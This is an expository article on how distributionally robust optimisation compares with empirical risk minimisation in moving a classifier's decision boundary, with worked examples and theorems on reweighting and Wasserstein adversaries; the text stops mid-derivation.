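# Empirical risk minimisation and distributionally robust optimisation: when worst-case training changes a classifier's decision boundary

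## Average risk, worst-case risk and the decision boundary

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". Practitioners usually choose the rule from a large family of candidates by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which selects the candidate with the lowest average loss on labelled training examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. The practitioner specifies a set of distributions that resemble the training data and selects the candidate whose highest expected loss over that set is lowest.

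ERM and DRO can return classifiers that disagree about many inputs, classifiers that differ only in their confidence, or the same classifier. The outcome depends mostly on which distributions are in the set DRO considers, and this varies a great deal between versions of DRO.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea of optimising for the worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

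### Scores, losses and the Bayes classifier

Each input $x$ has a label $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ when there are two classes. Most classifiers compute a score $g_\theta(x)$, a real number that depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, and then predict its sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. It is usually one threshold when the input is a single measurement, and a line or a curve when the input is two measurements.

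The size of the score measures confidence. Logistic regression, for example, converts a score $g$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$ that the label is $+1$. The score therefore contains more information than the boundary, and quite different scores can share one boundary. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten in a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ makes every score ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. It also doesn't change a point's distance to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. The margin is this distance for the nearest correctly classified training point.

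What practitioners finally care about is usually the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate. For any loss $\ell$, the risk of a classifier is its expected loss under a distribution $P$, and ERM minimises the version of that risk computed on $N$ training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)], \qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(g_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

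ERM gives each example the same weight, $1/N$. Several kinds of DRO differ from ERM only in those weights.

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise because a tiny change in $\theta$ either leaves it unchanged or makes it jump by flipping a prediction. Training therefore uses a smoother surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yg})$ or the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-yg)$. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes the same difficulty and remedy for a worst-case objective. However, a badly misclassified point can dominate an average surrogate loss in a way that it cannot dominate an error rate. The logistic loss is 0.05 for a correct prediction with a score of size 3, 0.64 for a correct prediction with a score of size 0.1, and 3.05 for a wrong prediction with a score of size 3. The corresponding 0-1 losses are 0, 0 and 1. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does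 Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, point out that most earlier analysis of DRO with reweighted examples assumed the same continuous loss for training and testing, whereas classifiers are trained with a surrogate loss and tested with the 0-1 loss.

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error rate on a given distribution. At each $x$ it predicts whichever label is more probable there. Computing it requires knowing the distribution, but it is the natural reference point. Hu and colleagues restate the standard result that minimising the true risk of the logistic, hinge or exponential surrogate loss yields the Bayes classifier if the family of scores includes every possible function. With a narrower family the guarantee can fail, as the following example shows.

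### A one-dimensional example

Suppose 80% of a population belongs to class A, with label $-1$, and 20% to class B, with label $+1$. Each member has one measurement $x$. It follows $N(-1,1)$, the normal distribution with mean $-1$ and variance 1, in class A and $N(+1,1)$ in class B.

The Bayes classifier predicts B wherever B contributes more to the population's density than A does:

$$0.2\, e^{-(x-1)^2/2} > 0.8\, e^{-(x+1)^2/2}.$$

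Taking logarithms and collecting the squares on one side gives

$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} > \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2x > \ln 4.$$

So the lowest-error threshold is $\ln(4)/2 \approx 0.693$. It lies to the right of the midpoint between the two means only because A is four times as common as B. With equal shares, the threshold would be $\ln(1)/2 = 0$.

A member of class A lands above the threshold with probability $1-\Phi(1.693)$, or 4.5%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A member of class B lands below it with probability $\Phi(-0.307)$, or 37.9%. The overall error rate is $0.8 \times 4.5\% + 0.2 \times 37.9\%$, about 11.2%. No classifier has a lower overall error rate on this population, but this one misclassifies more than a third of class B. Such a gap between the classes can lead people to consider a worst-case objective.

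ERM with the 0-1 loss approaches this threshold as the sample grows. So does logistic regression with a linear score, because the true log-odds of class B, $2x - \ln 4$, are linear in $x$. With the hinge loss, however, the ideal score is a step from $-1$ to $+1$, which no linear score can match, and the best linear score, found numerically, puts the threshold at about 0.717. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the error rate still rounds to 11.2%. But two surrogate losses can produce different boundaries under ERM alone, so a fair test of DRO against ERM has to use the same loss for both.

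Using the whole population rather than a sample removes sampling variation from the calculation. With a sample of 50 examples, the ERM threshold would vary around 0.693 from one draw to the next, and this variation would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the objective.

### Four adversaries

DRO chooses the classifier that solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)].$$

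The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is called the ambiguity set, and its size is called the radius. Researchers usually describe the formula as a game in which the learner picks a classifier, and an imagined adversary then picks whichever distribution $Q$ in the set makes that classifier do worst. In versions with a radius, setting it to zero leaves only the training distribution in the set, so DRO becomes ERM.

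There are two reasons for wanting this. One is that a finite sample differs from the population it was drawn from. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the lowest average loss attainable on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest true risk and typically below it, so a practitioner who trusts that figure will tend to see higher losses in use. The other is that the population may change between training and use. Namkoong, Deng and Kumar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, lecture notes from a course on trustworthy AI, cite drops of up to 11 to 14% in the performance of leading image classifiers after small changes of environment. The reason affects how the radius is set. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers guarding against sampling noise shrink the radius in proportion to $1/N$, whereas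 their own analysis of real shifts keeps it fixed.

Early work defined ambiguity sets by moments, for example by including every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so these sets included many implausible distributions. Later work mostly uses neighbourhoods of the training distribution, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists f-divergence and Wasserstein neighbourhoods as canonical examples. These two types and two closely related ones define the adversaries that matter for decision boundaries.

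| Name | What the adversary may do | What limits the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence DRO | Change the weights of single existing examples | The f-divergence from the original weights |
| Group DRO | Change the weights of whole, named groups | The list of groups |
| Wasserstein DRO | Move examples to new positions | The average distance moved |
| Adversarial training | Move every input | A fixed maximum distance for each input |

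In f-divergence DRO, the adversary multiplies the weight of each example $i$ by a factor $r_i \ge 0$. The factors must average 1 and satisfy $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(r_i) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the radius and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Setting $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. For example, suppose the adversary doubles the weight of one of four examples and multiplies the weights of the other three by two thirds. The chi-squared divergence is then $\frac14\left(1 + 3\cdot\frac19\right) = \frac13$, so the adversary can make this change only if $\delta \ge \frac13$. The adversary cannot add an input that is not in the data, however large the radius.

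*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines group DRO by letting the adversary choose any mixture of the named groups. In one of the paper's datasets, the groups are the four pairings of a bird type (waterbird or landbird) with a background (water or land). The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and the objective reduces to the highest group loss. This adversary has much less freedom than one that can pick out individual examples, but the method requires knowing the groups beforehand.

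The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth and moving a shovelful farther took more work. In the simplest version, the radius limits the average distance moved. With 100 training points and a radius of 0.1, the adversary may shift every point by 0.1, or move one point by 10 and leave the other 99 alone. The practitioner also has to decide whether labels can change. Treating a label change as an infinite distance restricts the adversary to changing the inputs.

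Adversarial training forbids that kind of concentration. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives its objective as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(g_\theta(x_i'), y_i),$$

with the largest change in any one coordinate as the measure of distance. Each input has its own allowance $\varepsilon$, and the adversary cannot transfer what one input leaves unused to another. The objective still belongs to the DRO family. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann describe a limiting form of the Wasserstein distance in which only the longest journey counts and the amount of mass that makes it is irrelevant, and they connect ambiguity sets of that form to adversarial training.

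The sections that follow put different adversaries on the same 80/20 population, with 0.693 as the common point of comparison.

### Boundary, confidence and reported risk

People who call one model more robust than another may mean any of three things, and only one of them concerns the boundary.

A new objective may move the boundary itself. If it shifted the threshold in the example from 0.693 to 0.9, every input between those values would change from class B to class A.

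A classifier's confidence can change while its decision boundary stays the same. The scores $2(x-0.693)$ and $x-0.693$ have the same sign for every $x$, so they give identical predictions. At $x=2$, however, the logistic formula converts them to probabilities of 93% and 79% for class B. Their surrogate losses differ, and a worst-case objective may well be lower for one than for the other.

Worst-case training may also leave the classifier unchanged and alter only the reported risk. With the threshold kept at 0.693, the error rate rises from 11.2% to 21.2% when the rule is evaluated on a population with equal numbers of A and B. The higher figure is a more cautious measure of the same rule. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) review a similar case outside classification, the estimation of a hidden moving quantity from noisy readings.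 With an f-divergence ambiguity set, the optimal estimation rule is often the same as without DRO and only the mean squared error increases, but the rule does change when the ambiguity set is based on moving probability mass.

Hu and colleagues prove that some robust objectives give a classifier the same decision boundary as ERM. The training procedure also matters, because a model with zero training loss is already optimal for both the average and the worst-group objective, as Sagawa and colleagues note. A drop in worst-case surrogate loss is therefore weak evidence that the boundary has moved. Showing that it has moved requires comparing the classifiers' predictions input by input.

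### Two popular claims

The common informal claim that robust training pushes the decision boundary outward, away from the data, depends on well-separated classes and an adversary that can move points. In that setting, if the ERM boundary runs close to one class, a boundary with a larger margin is safer. A reweighting adversary, however, leaves the points where they are. When the classes overlap, as A and B do, "outward" also has no single meaning, because a threshold that moves away from the mean of A at $-1$ moves towards the mean of B at $+1$. Any test of the claim must therefore specify which class the boundary is supposed to move away from.

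The other claim is that robust training makes the boundary depend less on single training points, but "robust" has two meanings here. Blanchet and colleagues contrast DRO with robust statistics, the older field that deals with outliers and recording errors. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the statistician sees them, and a single extreme value can move a sample mean arbitrarily far. The statistician therefore looks for a favourable correction of the sample, minimising the loss over possible corrections as well as over parameters. In DRO, the distribution changes after training, so the learner prepares for the least favourable one. The two approaches can treat the same unusual point in opposite ways. As Namkoong and colleagues explain, f-divergence DRO puts extra weight on regions of high loss, and a mislabelled training point very often has high loss.

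## Proofs about adversaries that reweight the data

The adversary in f-divergence DRO can only change how much each example counts. Hu and colleagues proved three theorems about this adversary, which together suggest that in classification, optimising for the worst-case reweighting usually leads back to the classifier that is best for the original training distribution. This result needs no assumption about the family of classifiers under the 0-1 loss, but for the surrogate losses that practitioners train with, the argument is guaranteed to hold only if the family is rich enough to contain the right score.

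### Error rates under a reweighting adversary

Consider a classifier with error rate $p$. Every example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary gains only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. It gains nothing by giving two misclassified examples different factors, because replacing both factors with their average leaves the weighted error rate unchanged and, since $f$ is convex, uses no more of the allowance. The same is true of two correctly classified examples, so the adversary needs only one factor for all the errors and one for all the correctly classified examples.

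Let $q$ be the error rate after reweighting. The factor on the errors is then $q/p$ and the factor on the correct examples is $(1-q)/(1-p)$. For the chi-squared divergence, the limit on the adversary becomes

$$p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1\right)^2 = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \delta,$$

and the largest error rate within reach is

$$q = \min\left\{1,\; p + \sqrt{\delta\, p(1-p)}\right\}.$$

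With $\delta = 0.5$, the adversary raises an error rate of 10% to 31.2%, and one of 20% to 48.3%. In the first case, it multiplies the weight of each error by 3.12 and the weight of each correct example by 0.76. The classifier with the lower original error rate still has the lower error rate after reweighting. This holds for any two classifiers whose worst-case error rates are below 1, because the formula increases with $p$ until it reaches 1.

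Hu and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the conclusion to every f-divergence. As long as the robust error rate is below 1, one classifier has a lower robust error rate than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate. The theorem holds for the true distribution and for a finite sample, and for any family of classifiers. A practitioner who tunes a setting such as the regularisation strength on held-out data will therefore pick the same value whether they use the robust or the ordinary error rate.

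In the running example, the threshold 0.693 has an error rate of 11.2% and a robust error rate of 33.5% at $\delta = 0.5$. Moving the threshold to 0 would raise the error rate to 15.9% and the robust error rate to 41.7%, so this adversary is no reason to move it.

The exception is saturation. Once $p$ reaches $1/(1+\delta)$, the adversary can put all the weight on the errors, and the robust error rate stays at 1 however much worse the classifier gets. At $\delta = 0.5$ this happens at an error rate of two thirds, which few useful two-class rules come near, but it becomes a real problem at larger radii. In the running example, no classifier has an error rate below 11.2%, so at any $\delta$ above about 7.9 every classifier has a robust error rate of 1. The ERM solution is still optimal, but so is a rule that always predicts B. DRO with the 0-1 loss can then return a different boundary from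 ERM, but only because all classifiers are tied.

Later work found the same equivalence for other criteria. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Its adversary may multiply any weight by up to $1/\alpha$. For the 0-1 loss, CVaR is $\min\{1, p/\alpha\}$, so it cannot change the ranking either. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) showed that the quantiles of the loss and many other criteria have the same property. This happens because the error rate fully determines the distribution of a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1, so any criterion computed from that distribution depends only on the error rate.

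Zhai and colleagues also found that choosing among classifiers at random can avoid this result. Suppose five classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 10\%$, because its errors fill the worst tenth of the data. If the practitioner picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has an expected loss above 0.2, so the CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average accuracy stays the same. A random mixture has no single decision boundary, however, so this method does not show where DRO would put one.

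### The sample size needed for a robust guarantee

In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (August 2026), Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss showed that robustness to reweighting can require extra data. By Theorem 1, every classifier that minimises the error rate on a sample also minimises the robust error rate on that sample. They start from this result and ask how large the sample must be before such a classifier's robust error rate on the whole population is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family.

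The adversary magnifies small error rates most. For small $p$, the chi-squared formula is roughly $\sqrt{\delta p}$, which is very steep near zero. At $\delta = 0.5$, a true error rate of 1% becomes a robust error rate of 8.0%. Getting the robust error rate down to 1% requires a true error rate of about 0.019%, roughly fifty times lower. If the family contains a perfect classifier, the true error rate of ERM falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so the learner needs about fifty times as many examples to reach a robust error rate of 1% as to reach a true error rate of 1%.

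Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove this for the Cressie-Read divergences, a family with $f_k(t) = (t^k - kt + k - 1)/(k(k-1))$ for an order $k > 1$. Setting $k=2$ gives half the chi-squared divergence, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $\delta = 2\rho$ in the formulas above. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and let $\eta$ be the accepted probability of failure. If some classifier in the family makes no errors on the population, the required sample size is of order

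$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k/(k-1)}}\right\}\left(v + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right).$$

Without that assumption, it is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max\{2,\,k/(k-1)\}}}\right\}\left(v + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right).$$

For the chi-squared divergence at a fixed radius, the number of samples required grows from $1/\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when a perfect classifier exists. Without one, the exponent stays at 2 and only the multiplier grows with the radius. Divergences of order $k$ below 2 require more samples. At $k = 1.5$, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ whether or not a perfect classifier exists. Setting $\rho = 0$ recovers the classical rates in every case.

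Zhou and Liu (2026) proved an earlier, much looser bound in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*. They showed that the gap to the best robust risk shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-(k-1)/(2k)}$, or $N^{-1/4}$ for chi-squared, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ would require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples. Their bound covers bounded losses in general, while the newer one relies on the structure of the 0-1 loss.

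These results do not favour DRO over ERM, because the lower bounds apply to every learning rule and ERM attains both rates up to logarithmic factors. The stricter guarantee requires more data whichever objective the practitioner minimises.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the limit of the family as $k$ falls to 1, and its rates are still unknown. It magnifies small error rates far more than the chi-squared divergence does. At a radius of 0.5, an error rate of one in a million becomes 0.07% under chi-squared and about 5.1% under Kullback-Leibler. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect that the sample size needed may no longer be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

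### Surrogate losses and an unrestricted family of scores

A surrogate loss takes many values, so the argument about one free number no longer applies. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2 uses a different argument and much stronger assumptions. It assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and may use any score function, that $f$ is differentiable, and that the surrogate belongs to a class that includes the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The robust solution then predicts the same labels as the Bayes classifier wherever the adversary's weight is not zero.

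The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input $x$ label A is more probable, but the robust classifier predicts B. That prediction can only be optimal if the adversary's weights make B look more probable than A at $x$. But B is the predicted label, so it has the lower loss. The adversary could raise the expected loss by shifting a little weight at $x$ from B to A, and the convexity of $f$ ensures that the shift stays within the allowance. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

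The qualification about weight matters for divergences that let the adversary give some inputs zero weight. The objective doesn't constrain the prediction at those inputs, so although one of the robust solutions agrees with the Bayes classifier there too, others may not. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, every weight is positive, so this disagreement can't arise.

The Kullback-Leibler case with the logistic loss can be solved exactly, and it shows what the adversary does change. Its best reply to a score is to multiply the weight of each example by

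$$r = \frac{e^{\ell/\gamma}}{Z},$$

where $\ell$ is the example's loss, $Z$ makes the factors average 1, and $\gamma > 0$ is a temperature whose value exhausts the allowance. A lower temperature concentrates the weight more sharply on high losses.

Consider one input $x$ with score $s$, and let $L(x)$ be the true log-odds of class B. If the label is B, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. If it is A, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{s})$. The ratio of the adversary's two weights is

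$$\left(\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1+e^{s}}\right)^{1/\gamma} = e^{-s/\gamma},$$

so after reweighting the log-odds at $x$ are $L(x) - s/\gamma$. The logistic loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds of the data it is fitted to. At the solution, then, $s = L(x) - s/\gamma$, which gives

$$s(x) = \frac{L(x)}{1 + 1/\gamma}.$$

The adversary divides the log-odds by a constant greater than 1, which moves every score towards zero without changing its sign. At the boundary, the score is zero and both labels have the same loss of $\ln 2$, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring either.

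In the running example, $L(x) = 2x - \ln 4$, so the robust score is $(2x - \ln 4)/(1+1/\gamma)$ and the threshold stays at 0.693. At a temperature of 1, which corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.10, the robust score is $x - 0.693$, half the ERM score of $2(x - 0.693)$. These are the two scores compared earlier. The DRO model is less confident than the ERM model, but both assign the same label to every input.

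Both scores are linear in $x$, so ordinary linear logistic regression would find them. The theorem assumes an unrestricted family, but the example only needs one that contains both scores.

### Steeper losses on finite data

In practice the data are finite and the model family is limited. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers this case for models with a single real-valued score, a differentiable loss, and a score that varies smoothly enough with the parameters to have a gradient. Linear models and neural networks are included. The theorem shows that any stationary point of the robust objective (a point where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss.

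A loss $\ell_{\text{steep}}$ is steeper than $\ell$ if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial g} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g}$$

for some function $h$ that is non-negative, non-constant and non-decreasing. The adversary supplies this function. At a robust solution it gives more weight to higher losses, and equal losses can share equal weights, so the weight on each example is a non-decreasing function of its loss. In the gradient, that weight multiplies the slope of the loss. The product is the slope of some other loss, and fitting that other loss by ERM leads to the same stationary point.

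With a Kullback-Leibler adversary at a temperature of 1, robust training with the logistic loss amounts to ordinary training with the exponential loss, an old surrogate not usually described as distributionally robust. Let $m = yg$. The logistic loss $\ell$ has slope $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$ in $m$, and the adversary weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell} = 1 + e^{-m}$. The product of the slope and this weight is $-e^{-m}$, which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$.

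For a convex loss and a linear model, the stationary point is the global optimum of both problems. For a neural network, it may be one of many stationary points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach.

Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ERM, targets a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, with more sensitivity to outliers as a side effect. This seems right where the family is rich, but Theorem 3 only equates DRO with ERM on a different loss, which depends on the data, the radius and the solution itself. Even under plain ERM, two surrogate losses can give different boundaries, as the logistic and hinge losses did in the running example. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that DRO and ERM with the same original loss give the same boundary.

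Another condition on $h$ is that the steeper loss is guaranteed to remain a sound surrogate only if the adversary gives positive weight to an example whose score is exactly zero. The Kullback-Leibler adversary always does. The CVaR adversary gives no weight to examples outside the worst fraction, so if the loss at a score of zero falls below its cutoff, the steeper loss is flat there when it should decrease towards the correct side. Holland notes that CVaR can then have optimal solutions that do not minimise the error rate, even with an unrestricted family.

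### Families too simple for the data

Tilted losses conveniently show what happens when the family is too small. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss with $\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$ and connect this objective to DRO. The gradient of the tilted loss weights each example in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$, exactly as the Kullback-Leibler adversary does at temperature $\gamma = 1/t$. Holland proves that minimising a tilted surrogate loss over an unrestricted family always yields a classifier with the lowest possible error rate, provided the surrogate is convex and slopes downwards at zero. Holland then gives an example in which restricting the family reverses the choice.

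The example has three possible inputs in the plane. Two common ones, $(-1, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(1, -1)$ with label $-1$, lie close to the origin. The rare one, $(2, -2)$ with label $+1$, lies farther out, on the same side as the common point labelled $-1$. The family contains only two scores, $s_1 = v_2 - v_1$ and $s_2 = v_1 - v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the coordinates. $s_1$ classifies only the common points correctly, and $s_2$ classifies only the rare point correctly. If the rare point has probability 10%, the logistic losses are as follows.

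| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the common points | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss on the rare point | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Average loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Highest loss | 4.02 | 2.13 |
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |

ERM picks $s_1$. An adversary that can put all its weight on one point makes the learner pick $s_2$, which is wrong nine times out of ten. A less extreme adversary can also cause this switch, since the tilted loss moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ once $t$ exceeds about 1.1. With a richer family, the learner would bend the boundary around the rare point and the conflict would disappear. By Theorem 1, the switch cannot happen with the 0-1 loss.

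This family is contrived, and the effect can be far milder. In the running example, if the learner uses the hinge loss with a linear score, ERM puts the threshold at 0.717. The Kullback-Leibler adversary at a temperature of 1 moves it to about 0.730, which raises the error rate by roughly 0.01 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 moves the threshold to 0.693, the Bayes value, because the reweighted hinge loss then behaves almost exactly like the exponential loss, for which a linear score is ideal here. A stronger adversary therefore doesn't push the boundary steadily in one direction.

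Statisticians know a related rule from the simpler problem of fitting a model with fixed weights that correct for a known shift in the inputs. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts that the weights matter when the true function lies outside the model family, as when a straight line has to approximate a quadratic, and that standard maximum likelihood needs no such correction when the function lies inside it. Because a straight line can't match a quadratic everywhere, the weights determine where it fits best. The parallel with DRO is only partial, since a DRO adversary may also weight the two labels differently at the same input.

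### Weights tied within groups

Hu and colleagues attribute their pessimistic theorems to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose letting the practitioner choose groups of examples and making all examples in a group share one weight, in which case none of the three theorems holds.

Apply group DRO to the running example, with the two classes as the groups, so that the robust error rate is the higher of the two class error rates. For a threshold $t$, they are

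$$e_A = 1 - \Phi(t+1), \qquad e_B = \Phi(t-1).$$

Raising $t$ lowers $e_A$ and raises $e_B$, so the higher of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens at $t = 0$, where each class has an error rate of 15.9%. No classifier can achieve a lower worst-class error rate, because 15.9% is the lowest possible error rate on an equal mixture of the classes, and the higher of two error rates can't be below their average. Training with the logistic loss gives the same threshold, because the score $2x$ is optimal for the equal mixture and, by symmetry, has the same average loss on both classes.

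So the boundary moves from 0.693 to 0. Class B's error rate falls from 37.9% to 15.9%, and class A's rises from 4.5% to 15.9%. Since A makes up 80% of the population, the overall error rate rises from 11.2% to 15.9%.

Under a chi-squared limit of $\delta$, the adversary can raise class B's share of the population from 0.2 to $0.2 + 0.4\sqrt{\delta}$. It gains nothing by going beyond 0.5, where the learner's best threshold makes the two class error rates equal. For any shares the adversary chooses, the learner's best threshold is half the logarithm of the ratio of A's new share to B's, so a limit that keeps B's share below 0.5 moves the threshold only part of the way to the equal-error threshold.

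| Radius $\delta$ | Threshold, separate weights | Threshold, weights tied by class | Error on A (tied) | Error on B (tied) | Overall error (tied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.362 | 8.7% | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.034 | 15.0% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.5625 or more | 0.693 (until saturation) | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The adversary with tied weights is the weaker of the two, since it could make every one of its moves with separate weights as well. Yet it is the one that changes the classifier. Comparing the two robust error rates explains why. For a chi-squared radius small enough that no weight reaches zero, Hu and colleagues show that the robust risk with tied weights is

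$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall risk, and $p_z$ and $R_z$ are the share and risk of group $z$. This is the average plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of risk *across groups*. The earlier formula, $p + \sqrt{\delta p(1-p)}$, is the average plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the loss *across examples*. For a 0-1 loss, the error rate fixes the standard deviation across examples, so that term can never separate two classifiers with equal error rates. The standard deviation across groups depends on where the errors fall. At $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold 0.693 has a robust error rate of 20.7% with tied weights, and the threshold 0, where the classes have equal error rates, stays at 15.9%. With separate weights the order was the reverse, 33.5% against 41.7%.

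For surrogate losses, the proof of Theorem 2 requires the adversary to shift weight between two labels at a single input. The proof fails for an adversary with one weight per class, because favouring A at one $x$ means favouring it at every $x$. The Kullback-Leibler adversary with separate weights divides the log-odds by a constant, which leaves their zero in place, whereas an adversary that weights whole classes moves the zero by adding a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class weights.

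The boundary moves only when the ERM classifier's error rate differs between groups and another classifier in the family can narrow the difference. If the practitioner assigned people to groups by tossing a coin, every classifier would have the same error rate in each group of a large population, so the adversary could not raise the error by reweighting the groups.

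## Proofs about adversaries that move mass within a Wasserstein ball

An adversary that moves examples can exploit their distance from the decision boundary, which one that only reweights them cannot. Pushing an example across the boundary uses up more of the Wasserstein radius the farther away the example lies, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have quite different worst cases. Wasserstein DRO can therefore change the boundary even under the 0-1 loss, where f-divergence DRO cannot. With a linear classifier and a surrogate loss, however, it often amounts to adding a penalty on the size of the weights to ERM, as practitioners have done for decades.

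### The cost of moving and relabelling

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, set the cost of turning a labelled example $(x,y)$ into $(x',y')$ at

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \lVert x-x'\rVert + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}[y\neq y'].$$

The practitioner chooses the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ that measures distance between inputs, and $\kappa$ is the cost of changing a label. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much probability travels from each labelled point of a distribution $P$ to each labelled point of a distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan,

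$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big],$$

and the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. With ten training examples, moving one of them by a distance of 2 costs 0.2, and relabelling one costs $\kappa/10$.

When $\kappa$ is infinite, the adversary cannot change labels. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) use this setting in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, as does the derivation below.

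### From a transport budget to a norm penalty

Take a linear score $w\cdot x + b$ and a convex loss $\ell(m)$ that depends only on $m = y(w\cdot x+b)$. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that it changes by at most $K$ times the change in $m$. For the hinge and logistic losses, $K=1$.

The fastest rate at which the score can change per unit of distance is the dual norm of the weights,

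$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le 1} w\cdot v.$$

Moving an example by a distance $r$ therefore raises its loss by at most $K\lVert w\rVert_* r$. Since the average distance moved is at most $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $\rho K\lVert w\rVert_*$. Kuhn and colleagues use Kantorovich and Rubinstein's duality theorem to obtain the same kind of bound for any Lipschitz loss.

The adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes. It detaches a small fraction $\eta$ of one example's mass, which is $\eta/N$ of the total, and moves it a distance $\rho N/\eta$ in the direction that lowers $m$ fastest. The cost is $(\eta/N)(\rho N/\eta) = \rho$, exactly the budget. As $\eta$ shrinks, the detached sliver travels farther, and the loss climbs at close to its steepest slope for almost the whole journey. (The hinge and logistic losses are steepest where $m$ is very negative, which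 is where the sliver goes.) The gain in average loss then approaches

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\cdot K\lVert w\rVert_*\cdot\frac{\rho N}{\eta} = \rho K\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

The upper bound is therefore the exact worst case, and Wasserstein DRO solves

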